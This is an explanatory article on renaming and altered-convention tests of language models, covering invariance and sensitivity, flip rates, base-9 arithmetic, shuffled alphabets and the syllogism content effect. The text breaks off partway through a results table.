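# Renaming Tests: Do Language Models Follow Meaning or Surface Labels?

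## What a renaming test is and how its result is read

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of earlier writing. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share each model gets right. This score doesn't show how a model reached its answers, because different methods can produce the same score. For example, a model given the rules of chess and a position can work out the legal moves from those rules, or it can draw on the many chess texts in its training data, where the word "rook" appears with moves in straight lines.

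A renaming test helps show whether a model follows a problem's meaning or its surface labels. An experimenter changes the names in the problem, keeps everything else the same, and compares the model's answers before and after. This is a form of ablation, which means removing one factor from a system to see what depended on it. If the answers change, the model was using the labels. Using them can be reasonable, because names usually carry information, and a reader who takes "rook" for a chess piece is nearly always right. It becomes a fault when the problem already contains everything needed to solve it and the name still affects the answer.

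### Which names may change

In a small puzzle, Anna is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carla, and the solver must say who is tallest. Replacing the names with Dora, Emil and Fay would not change the reasoning needed to solve it.

Logicians have an exact rule for which renamings preserve meaning. In the lambda calculus, a notation for functions, λx.x² and λy.y² both stand for the function that squares its input. The x is a bound variable, meaning that λx introduces it and it refers to nothing outside the expression. Two expressions that differ only in the names of their bound variables are alpha-equivalent. Selinger's *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus* (2008) requires that the new name not already occur in the expression. Without this condition, renaming x to y in λx.(x + y) would turn a function that adds y to its input into one that doubles its input. The rule does not cover free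 variables, which are those that no λ introduces. In an example from *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (2021), λx.(x + y) matches λp.(p + y) but not λq.(q + z), because y and z may stand for different things.

Consistent renaming carries the rule over to whole problems. It replaces each name by exactly one new name everywhere, so that no two names merge and all relations stay the same. If Anna and Carla both became Dora, the puzzle would have Dora taller than Emil and Emil taller than Dora, and no solution. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, define a renaming as a one-to-one mapping that shuffles the interchangeable symbols and leaves all others alone. Write x for the problem, r for the renaming and f for the model, so that f(x) is the model's answer. The requirement is then

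f(r(x)) = r(f(x)).

The left side is the model's answer to the renamed problem, and the right side is its answer to the original problem, with the renaming applied afterward. For the puzzle, both sides should be "Dora". If an answer, such as "yes" or 7, contains no renamed symbol, the right side is just f(x). A model that meets the requirement is invariant, meaning that when only labels change, its answer stays the same apart from the renaming.

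Ordinary language models come with no guarantee of this. They store a separate learned set of numbers for each piece of text, so "Anna" and "Dora" enter the calculation as different quantities. Işık and Li built a network that provably satisfies the equation for every renaming, but it has to know in advance which symbols are interchangeable. For models without such a guarantee there is a graded score, alpha-covariance, which comes from *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (2024). The experimenter poses one problem under several renamings, translates the answers back into the original names and counts how many different answers remain:

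alpha-covariance = 1 − (different answers − 1) / (renamings − 1).

If ten renamings produce four different answers, the score is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67. A score of 1 means that all the renamings produced the same answer, and 0 means that each produced a different one.

Problems in plain language are harder to rename fairly because no λ marks the names that are safe to change. For example, readers of the puzzle know without being told that if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, then Anna is taller than Carla. If "blicks" replaces "is taller than", they can no longer infer this. The new puzzle has a solution only if the experimenter states the missing rule, and without it a wrong answer is not evidence against the model.

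Checking a renamed test can take a lot of work. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a benchmark on recognising insincere politeness, includes a test with renamed characters. The researchers drew up two sets of pseudonyms for names, aliases and titles, and used a program to confirm that every replacement could be reversed. They then used two language models to look for accidental changes in meaning. They still discarded 17 of 525 questions, which either depended on a name or raised doubts they could not settle. On the remaining 508, the scores of four of the five models fell by between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average.

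### Kinds of change

Experimenters have used several sorts of replacement, and they do not all test the same thing.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral label | Anna, Ben and Carla become Person1, Person2 and Person3 |
| Random string | "is taller than" becomes "xq7vd", with its rule written out |
| Nonsense word | "is taller than" becomes "blicks", with its rule written out |
| Misleading label | "is taller than" becomes "is shorter than", with a note that in this puzzle the phrase means having the greater height |
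| Altered convention | 27 + 62 makes 89 in ordinary counting and 100 in base 9 |

Random strings and nonsense words are neutral labels too, because they suggest nothing about the role of what they name. A misleading label is a real word whose ordinary meaning conflicts with its role in the problem. An altered convention goes further than any renaming because it changes a rule that people usually take for granted, and therefore the correct answer. The equation above no longer applies, and the experimenter has to compare the model's accuracy under the old and new rules.

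The choice of replacement names can matter a good deal. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal logical language and asked for the exact state of play after five moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, was right 73% of the time with the original names, 64% with random strings, 58% with placeholders such as term1 and term2, and 52% with everyday nouns such as "chair" and "forest". The experimenters had picked the nouns as neutral, yet all four models gave the lowest share of exact answers with them. The experimenters attribute this to the nouns' real-world meanings, which clash with the rules of the game. They suspect that models may mix up the placeholders because they look so alike. Telling term41 from term47 is an auxiliary demand,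 an extra skill that the renamed version requires but that nobody meant to measure. Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS 120B fell from 39% to 8% with placeholders.

A renamed problem can also be too easy to recognise. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, describe a logic exercise about dogs in which the experimenter has replaced "dogs" with "headphones". A model that has memorised the original can change the word back and give the remembered answer. This is called re-identification, and it lets the model pass the test without any reasoning about headphones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it also happened in Mystery Blocksworld, a planning puzzle under false names, where a model recognised the familiar puzzle even though the names were random strings. Wu and colleagues expect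 less re-identification with changes such as base 9, where a model has to work with the new rule and cannot simply swap the words back.

### The opposite test

A model could pass every renaming test while ignoring the details of the text. For example, a model that always answers with the first person mentioned says "Anna" before the renaming and "Dora" after, which satisfies the equation. The experimenter can catch this by changing one word that matters, so that the puzzle reads "Anna is *shorter* than Ben, and Ben is taller than Carla." The right answer is now Ben, but the model would still say "Anna". A model has sensitivity if its answer changes when the meaning changes, even though almost all the words stay the same. Researchers have run the same kind of test on moral scenarios, where a few letters determine whether an act is harmful.

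Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, ran this kind of test on 50 programming exercises. They reversed a pivotal word, such as "max" to "min", and ran the programs that six models wrote against the tests for the *unchanged* exercise. A program that still passed had solved the old problem. Only 54% of the programs failed those tests and so counted as having adapted. That figure is probably too high, since a program with an ordinary bug also fails, and the models had failed some 8 to 15% of the exercises before any edit. The function's descriptive name seems to have been a strong cue for the old solution. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with the neutral "solved", the share that counted as adapted rose to about two thirds.

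Both tests are older than today's chatbots. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed the invariance test from software engineering and applied it to programs that classify messages as positive or negative. Swapping one person's name for another changed the classification in 2 to 15% of cases, depending on the program. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to examples from ten existing datasets so that the right answer changed, and scores fell by up to 25%. They warned that such tests have only negative predictive power, meaning that a failure reveals a fault but a pass cannot confirm that the model would handle untried edits.

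### Reading the numbers

Suppose that a researcher puts 100 problems to a model, each in its original and its renamed version, with these results:

| | Renamed version right | Renamed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 70 | 12 |
| **Original wrong** | 8 | 10 |

Accuracy is 82% on the original problems and 78% on the renamed ones, a drop of 4 points. The flip rate, the share of pairs where the model gets one version right and the other wrong, is 20%. Neither the drop nor the flip rate determines the other. With accuracies of 82% and 78%, the flip rate could be anywhere from 4% to 40%. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out the extreme case, in which two sets of answers are both 50% correct but never agree.

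Whether the drop is reliable depends on how the flips split. McNemar's test, which *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) applied to original and reworded benchmark questions, sets aside the 80 pairs with an unchanged result and treats the other 20 as coin tosses. If renaming were as likely to help as to hurt, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time (p ≈ 0.50), so there is no reliable evidence that the new names made the model worse. The p-value would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the split were at least 15 to 5. But the result still differed in one pair out of five, which the accuracy figures alone don't show.

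Real data look much like this. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) swapped easily confused words in science questions and found a net change near zero on every model, though around fifty answers changed on each. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a small model that went from wrong to right on 102 questions under paraphrase and from right to wrong on 149. With that many flips, even the net loss of 1.9 points is statistically reliable (149 against 102 gives p below 0.01). Other trials are too small to be conclusive. *INDUCTION* (2026) renamed the symbols P, Q and R in 30 logic problems to Foo, Bar and Blorp. Gemini 3 fell from 40% to 33% and GPT-5.2 rose from 67% to 73%, a change of two problems each.

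Studies define a flip differently, which can mislead readers. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a flip only when the model was right before the change and wrong after it, so only 12 of the 20 flips above would count. Counting right and wrong answers also misses cases where a model replaces one wrong answer with another, which may have happened in some of the 10 remaining pairs.

The flips may not be caused by the names, because many models choose their words partly at random. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, two runs on the identical text will disagree in 42% of cases (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends averaging over repeated runs and comparing results question by question. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, doing both reduces the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and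 4.

Rewording is a second source of flips, and often a larger one. With the random choice switched off, *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that one small model's scores varied about 58 times as much between wordings as between reruns. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, the first would look like bias. They also found that flips grow more common as a paraphrase alters more of the text, so a fair comparison needs a paraphrase about as extensive as the edit under study. Consistent renaming can change nearly every line of a problem, so its flip rate means little without such a baseline. If a renaming flips no more answers than a paraphrase does, the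 result gives no sign that names matter more than other words, though the model still depends on wording.

### Invariance and sensitivity together

Neither test is enough alone, and the two results together give four possibilities.

| | Answer follows a change of meaning | Answer ignores a change of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer survives renaming** | The model works from the relations in the problem | The model gives a stock answer to a familiar kind of problem |
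| **Answer changes under renaming** | The model works from the relations but needs helpful names to keep track of them | The model answers from a surface cue |

The model that always picks the first person mentioned belongs at the top right, as does one that recognises a well-known exercise whatever names it uses and recites the usual solution. At the bottom right, the answer depends on a surface cue, which is a word or format that appears with an answer in the training data without being the reason for it. For example, if a model always chose the one man in the group as the tallest, changing Ben to Beth would change its answer, but changing "taller" to "shorter" would not.

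The bottom left is the hardest to interpret. A model that reasons well about Anna and Ben but makes mistakes when the names are random strings belongs there, and its errors may come from an auxiliary demand more than from reliance on the old names. A model that guesses at random would end up there too if the experimenter counted every changed answer as a response to the new meaning. The opposite test therefore has to check that the new answer is correct, not just that it changed.

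## Familiar tasks under changed conventions: number bases and shuffled alphabets

In 2023, Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks that language models already did fairly well and wrote a second version of each, changing a convention but not the method of solving the task. They explained the changed convention in the prompt and gave both versions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. Later experiments borrowed heavily from this design.

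"Reasoning or Reciting?" treats a task as a function of the input x and a set of conditions w that people normally leave unstated. For addition, x might be 27 + 62, and w includes the convention of counting in tens. Switching to base 9 changes w, so the only digits are 0 to 8 and the second column from the right counts nines.

- **Base 10:** 7 + 2 makes 9, which fits in the units column. Then 2 + 6 makes 8, and the sum is 89.
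- **Base 9:** 7 + 2 makes one nine and no units, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the solver writes another 0 and carries 1, and the sum is 100.

Addition in base 9 differs from addition in base 10 only in that a column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that has learned column addition as a general procedure should do about equally well in both bases. When told to think step by step, GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested, got 98.2% of 1,000 two-digit sums right in base 10 but 38.6% in base 9.

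The base-9 sums were slightly harder because Wu and colleagues kept only those whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so every one involves a carry. But carrying can't explain much of the drop, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 base-10 sums right without writing out its steps, and many of those also involve a carry.

### Did the model understand the new rule?

If a model overlooks the instruction to use base 9, its low score is weak evidence about its ability to add in that base. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next. The number after 18 is 19 in base 10 but 20 in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of 200 such questions correctly in base 9, so it mostly understood the rule even though it failed to add with it.

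The check also gives a reason to set aside the results for Claude and PaLM-2. Half of the 200 questions were about numbers ending in 0, and the number after 30 is 31 in either base. A model that kept counting in base 10 would therefore score 50%. Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 53.5%, and with step-by-step prompting both got fewer than 1% of the base-9 sums right. Both models may have worked in base 10 throughout, so GPT-4's results are more useful evidence.

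These are its results on seven of the tasks, again with step-by-step prompting:

| Task | Altered convention | Usual version | Altered version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Locating three objects in a room | Compass directions turned by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |
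| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | One matching rule reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | A key other than C major | 64% | 45% | 94% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises rewritten to defy common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

In the room task, GPT-4 had to state the new compass directions in the same reply as its answer. It stated them correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9 of 100 rooms. Of the six alterations, the 180° turn lowered accuracy the most, but even the mildest, swapping north and south, lowered it by 27 points.

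In the chess test, each opening was legal under exactly one of the two set-ups, so a model that kept judging by ordinary chess would have scored about 12% on the altered version. GPT-4 scored 54%, which is close to chance. The swap affected its answers, but it could not reliably work out which moves were legal, even though it could identify where the pieces stood.

Familiarity seems to matter more than closeness to the usual rule. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which programmers use, but only 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, although these are closer to base 10. PaLM-2's score on the room task rose from 84% to 95% when north and south were swapped. In the "usual" version, the vertical axis pointed down, as it does in most image-processing software. The swap made it point up, as on an ordinary graph, which may be more common in PaLM-2's training data.

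Wu and colleagues suspect memorisation, partly because longer numbers reduced GPT-4's accuracy much less in base 10. Going from two digits to four lowered it from 98% to 83% in base 10 and from 74% to 9% in base 16. But memory of individual sums can't fully explain the results, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Their phrase "narrow, non-transferable procedures" is a better description, because GPT-4 had a well-practised way of adding in base 10 that it could not readily adjust.

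After 16 worked examples, the model's base-9 accuracy rose from 39% to 88%, and its base-8 accuracy reached 99.9%. Wu and colleagues stress that in the less common bases the gains levelled off before the gap to base 10 had closed. The rise also means that much of the original drop reflects how a 2023 model performed without examples, rather than the limit of its ability.

### Mapping back, and the cost of extra steps

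When a task's convention is changed, a model can still sometimes map the problem back to its familiar form. In one task, a model had to write code that draws an object upside down. It could have written code for an upright drawing and added a command to rotate it, so Wu and colleagues banned such commands. They found no similar way to prevent this in the logic exercises, and they suspect that mapping back contributed to GPT-4's high score there.

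A model can also avoid adding directly in base 9, though less easily, by working in base 10. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks addition in base 8 into a conversion to base 10, an ordinary sum and a conversion back. In base 9, the same method converts 27 to 25 and 62 to 56, adds them to get 81, and writes 81 as 100. A model that does this has understood the new rule, but it has more steps to get wrong, so the test measures conversion as well as addition.

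The extra conversion is an auxiliary demand that could explain any drop in performance under an altered convention. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for the music task, where a musician may recall a tune in C major and then shift it to the new key, which takes two steps instead of one. They answer that relying on this two-step method may be a sign of dependence on the familiar key. This is a fair answer if the question is whether the skill is general, but a failure in the conversion doesn't show that the model lacks the original skill.

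### The dispute over letter strings

The same problem led to a long argument about alphabet puzzles. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed such puzzles as a small domain for studying analogy. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave them to GPT-3 and 57 students, and GPT-3 scored above the students' average on most types of problem. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being specifically trained to do so.

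Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that similar puzzles may have been in GPT-3's training data. They invented an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z and continues with t n j r q a, printed it in the prompt, and widened the step from one letter to two. For example, x y l k becomes x y l b, because b is two places after k, so t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six types of problem, while 121 students did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 could still solve the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which need no letter from outside the string.

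This experiment changed both the alphabet and the step size. When Hodel and West widened the step but kept the ordinary alphabet, GPT-3's accuracy fell on five of the six puzzle types, so the new alphabet caused only part of the drop. Their check that GPT-3 could process the new alphabet was also lenient. They tested it on one-step puzzles in that alphabet and accepted that it could because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one type.

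Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their simplest puzzles, they kept the step at one letter and moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new places. They also made alphabets out of symbols, and used the same prompt with the ordinary alphabet as a control. More than 250 people and three GPT models attempted the puzzles. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores fell when the alphabet changed, most steeply with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The contrast was clear only on the simplest puzzles. When Lewis and Mitchell added a complication, such as reversing the order of the letters, people's scores fell to 36% and GPT-4's to 27%.

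The same study includes a test closer to plain renaming, which the models passed. In these puzzles, a grid of digits follows a pattern, and the solver fills in the empty cell. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out puzzles that depend on numerical order, GPT-4 scored 79% instead of 81%. When they kept the digits but moved the empty cell from its usual place at the bottom right, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people did slightly better than before. Unfamiliar symbols alone therefore caused little difficulty. The alphabet puzzles were harder because the model also had to use an unfamiliar order.

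### Was counting the problem?

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier version of Lewis and Mitchell's study. They argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count to find each letter's position, and that language models are known to count badly. In Hodel and West's alphabet, for example, b f z t are letters 6 to 9 and n is letter 10, so changing b f z t to b f z n changes 6 7 8 9 to 6 7 8 10. By the same rule, p d i c, letters 21 to 24, should become p d i s, because s is letter 25.

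To test this, they gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It usually did so without being told to, mostly to look up letter positions. It solved 40 of 60 one-step problems and 30 of 60 two-step problems, about as well as the 196 people who took the same test. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. A second invented alphabet gave nearly the same result, which makes it unlikely that the model had seen the answers.

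One group of failures fits the counting explanation well. In ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a string by a letter two places further along the alphabet. In nine of them, it did not run code to measure the step, treated the step as one place, and gave the wrong answer. In the tenth, it ran the code and answered correctly.

Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise, because a solver can see that n comes after t in the printed alphabet without knowing that t is the ninth letter. Their comprehension checks support this. Where letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. A one-step puzzle that replaces the last letter with its successor requires no other knowledge of the alphabet, so poor counting is not enough to explain GPT-4's failures on such puzzles. The counting explanation works better against Hodel and West, whose puzzles do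 require the solver to measure a distance. It may also partly explain the failures of older models, which had trouble with the alphabet itself. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly in only 82% of the cases where letters had moved.

The comprehension checks are not conclusive, because naming one neighbour on request is easier than noticing that neighbours matter and producing the whole string at once. Lewis and Mitchell did not ask the models to write out any working. The same issue weakens the reply by Webb and colleagues, who told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code typically reasoned at length first. The improvement may therefore come partly from the written working rather than from better counting. The nine failures suggest that the code did matter, but they are few, and the model decided when to run the code.

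Lewis and Mitchell also point out that code turns the puzzle into one about ordinary numbers, which is a form of mapping back. The reply shows that GPT-4 could solve analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet about as well as people if it had the right tool. It does not show that GPT-4 could use "next" in a new order as readily as in the old one, and the evidence is against that. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) found that another model, Llama-3.1 70B, became less accurate the more the alphabet departed from the usual one. Counting positions is equally hard however many letters are displaced, so the gradual decline looks more like reliance on the memorised order wherever it still holds than like counting.

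### Digits that spell out a question

Changing the number base or the alphabet adds work, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, largely avoided this problem by keeping the extra work constant. They gave models a table that assigns a new symbol to each digit and to the plus and equals signs, and a sum written in those symbols. The model always had to translate and add, while the meaning of the symbols varied.

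In the hardest condition, the symbols were words that together formed a question. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8, "capital" for 2, "of" for 5 and "France" for the plus sign. The sum 34825 + 6071 then read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response was either 40896 or the same number written in the new symbols. Each model attempted each of the five sums ten times in every condition.

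| What the symbols look like | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 94% | 100% |
| A question with a short answer | 40% | 88% | 94% |

GPT-4o fell from 94% to 40% because the meaning of the words interfered with the calculation itself. The work of translation can't explain the fall, since it was the same throughout. GPT-4o wasn't answering the wrong question either, because it attempted the sum every time and never answered "Paris". With only five sums, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the direction is clear for this model.

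De Leeuw and colleagues conclude more broadly that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities and that writing out their working may sometimes make their answers worse. Their evidence for the second point is that only the two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, ever answered the question instead of doing the sum. But o1 did this in 3 of 50 attempts and was still the most accurate model in the study. The figures for R1 are hard to use because its reported accuracy is identical to GPT-4o's in four of the five conditions, which may be a copying error. The results fit the narrower claim that misleading words badly disrupted one ordinary model and barely affected the best reasoning model.

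### Newer models

By late 2026, shuffled alphabets no longer seriously hindered the strongest model in a new comparison. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on 1,200 of Webb and colleagues' problems. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, solved 99% of the one-step problems and 97% of the two-step ones. Kimi-K3 solved 91% and 85%. The weakest model, GLM-5.3, solved 59% and 30%, the latter well below the 51.5% people averaged on two-step problems in the earlier study.

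GPT-5.4 did so well on these problems with the shuffled alphabet that it could hardly have scored higher with the ordinary one. We don't know how much the shuffling affected the other models, because Long and colleagues did not run the same problems with the ordinary alphabet. They also do not state whether the models could run code, so the result doesn't settle the argument about counting. The problems had been public since 2024, so some models may have been trained on text containing this particular alphabet.

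Some of the low scores may also reflect ambiguous puzzles. Several models did worst at repairing a string with one wrong letter, and Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of the two-step problems of this type. GPT-4 with code had failed all 20 of its letter-repair problems, but Webb and colleagues found that 16 of those answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. Sorting problems have the same ambiguity. If x k l y w becomes x y l k w, the intended rule is to put the letters in alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, so some of the errors they counted may be reasonable readings of the puzzle.

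Models that score well on short problems may score lower on longer ones. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) altered facts instead of conventions, by giving models databases whose entries contradict common knowledge. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on the true and altered data when it only had to read a single cell. When it had to combine tables or reason at greater length, it did 10 points worse on the altered data than on the true data, and 19 points worse on the hardest questions.

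## Logic with nonsense predicates and unbelievable conclusions

Common knowledge can also interfere when a model only has to judge whether a conclusion follows. The usual test material is the syllogism, an argument whose two premises and conclusion relate three terms. Here is one syllogism in three versions:

| Version | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | All roses are flowers. All flowers are plants. | All roses are plants. |
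| Unbelievable | All roses are insects. All insects are fish. | All roses are fish. |
| Nonsense | All blips are mords. All mords are tavs. | All blips are tavs. |

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. We can picture each term as a circle around the things it applies to. In every version, the first circle lies inside the second and the second lies inside the third, so the first must lie inside the third, whatever the circles contain. The three versions are consistent renamings of one another, and an invariant model should call all of them valid. The second version's false premises don't affect its validity, which depends only on what would follow if they were true.

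Logicians also use renaming to expose bad arguments. "All roses are plants, and all flowers are plants, so all roses are flowers" sounds valid because every statement in it is true. If dogs, cats and animals replace roses, flowers and plants, the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes "all dogs are cats". The argument about roses has the same form, so it is also invalid.

### Family relations without their names

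An early experiment with meaningless names came from Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*. They generated ten family trees, each with 26 people and about 35 basic facts about parents and gender. Rules defined 28 further relations. For example, if x is y's sister and y is z's mother, then x is z's aunt. One version kept the ordinary names of the relations, and the other called them r1, r2 and so on. The models had three tasks:

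- **Deduction:** use the facts and rules to judge whether a new statement is true.
- **Induction:** work out a rule from many facts that fit it.
- **Abduction:** pick out the facts and the rule that explain an observation.

GPT-4 did much worse with the symbols on all three, and conventional logic programs beat it throughout:

| Task | Ordinary names | r1, r2, … | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
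| Deduction, after worked examples | 91% | 68% | 100% |
| Induction, without examples | 54% | 9% | 57% |
| Abduction, after worked examples | 69% | 44% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50% on deduction and about 4% on induction. Without worked examples, the gap in abduction shrank to two percentage points (33% against 31%). Tang and colleagues concluded that models rely heavily on word meanings and questioned whether the models had mastered formal reasoning.

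Another of their results makes the drop in deduction harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored 90.4% on the version with ordinary names when they deleted the rules, compared with 90.0% with the rules included. It already knew what an aunt was, so it could ignore the rules. With symbols, it couldn't use that knowledge and had to rely on the rules alone. The original 91% is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4 followed stated rules, and the fall to 68% doesn't measure a loss of that skill. The two versions also differed in format. Tang and colleagues used plain sentences with the ordinary names and logical notation with the symbols, because the models tended to do better that way.

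Replacing names that carried no useful knowledge, such as changing "Alice" to "e1", did little harm. In a second set of puzzles, with premises such as "The bear likes the dog", ChatGPT scored 69% on the one-step problems with or without the animals' names. Misleading labels, such as "sister" in place of "mother", had mixed effects. In deduction, GPT-4 scored 73% with them, better than with neutral symbols, while ChatGPT fell to 49%, no better than guessing.

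### Measuring the content effect

The content effect is the influence of a conclusion's believability on whether an argument is judged valid. To measure it, an experimenter needs valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions. Suppose that a model has these accuracies:

| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 95% | 85% |
| **Invalid** | 80% | 95% |

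This model does worst on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones, where logic and belief conflict. A model that went by belief alone would score 0% on these two groups and 100% on the others, so these two groups are the best test of whether a model follows the logic.

SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 to the content effect in 2026. The task measures the effect by averaging the four gaps between neighbouring cells, two across the rows and two down the columns. Here the gaps are 10, 15, 15 and 10 points, so the content effect is 12.5 points.

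The measure also picks up a bias unrelated to belief. A model that called every argument valid would score 100% on the top row and 0% on the bottom row, which would give it a content effect of 50.

### People are lenient too

People also accept an argument more readily when they believe its conclusion. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) traces this finding to a 1983 study by the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard. Later researchers found similar effects in language models.

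This weakens the argument that a model affected by content is not reasoning, because the same argument would imply that people do not reason either. To rule out reasoning, a critic would have to show that the model relies on content *alone*, and above-chance scores in the conflict groups are evidence against that. Some influence of belief is also sensible in everyday life, because an absurd conclusion is a good reason to recheck the argument.

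A model that shares a human bias is still a poor choice for checking arguments. The bias may also have different causes in models and people, since a model trained on human writing could be copying human mistakes.

### What the 2026 competition found

The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training, with 234 to 246 in each of the four groups. One of them argues, in simpler words, that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, so all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow. The English test set held another 191 syllogisms, and the combined score was

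accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

If a system has no content effect, its score equals its accuracy. The model in the example above has an accuracy of 88.75% and a content effect of 12.5, which gives a score of only 24.6.

At least two teams reached a perfect 100. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with A, B and C in place of its terms. A simple program then looked up whether that form was valid. This works because every syllogism has one of 256 forms, of which 24 are valid in traditional logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used a similar table. Both teams removed the content effect by renaming the terms, but the programs judged validity, so the perfect scores don't show that a language model can do so without being swayed by content.

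Gemini 3 Flash on its own judged 98.4% of the arguments correctly, yet its combined score was only 45.7. Kartáč and colleagues explain that even a few errors can lower the combined score sharply. Each group in the test had only about 48 arguments, so one wrong answer lowers that group's accuracy by 2 points. This produces a content effect of about 1 and cuts the combined score from 100 to 58. Even with 1,000 arguments, one error would take more than 15 points off the score.

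A model with no bias still makes errors, and they rarely fall evenly across the groups. If its true accuracy is a and each group has N arguments, Kartáč and colleagues show that its measured content effect will average about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

For an accuracy of 98% and 48 arguments per group, this is 2.3. Gemini 3 Flash's measured effect was 2.1, so its low score is not evidence that believability affected its answers. Muhamad and colleagues attribute two of its errors to believable conclusions, but two errors are too few to establish a bias. Kartáč and colleagues compared the submissions with simulated unbiased models and found a significant content effect in only four submissions. Their own system ranked 19th of 35 under this score, which gave them a reason to dislike it, but their arithmetic is correct.

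Some small models did show a clear bias. On 500 of the training syllogisms, Qwen3 4B scored 84% with a content effect of 14.7, where the formula predicts less than 4 for an unbiased model. Translating the arguments into logical notation did not help when the predicates kept their ordinary names, as in computer(x). On those formulas, Qwen's accuracy was 79% and its content effect was 20.2. These accuracies are approximate because some of the official answers were wrong. Kartáč and colleagues checked the 21 apparent errors made by their full system, which paired Qwen with a theorem prover, and found that ten were mistakes in the dataset's labels.

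A breakdown by group is more informative than the combined score. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, tested two methods on the 960 training syllogisms. The first took a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt, using three openly available models. In the second, a language model translated each argument for a logic solver, which then judged its validity.

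| Group | Majority vote | Logic solver |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 95.9% | 50.5% |
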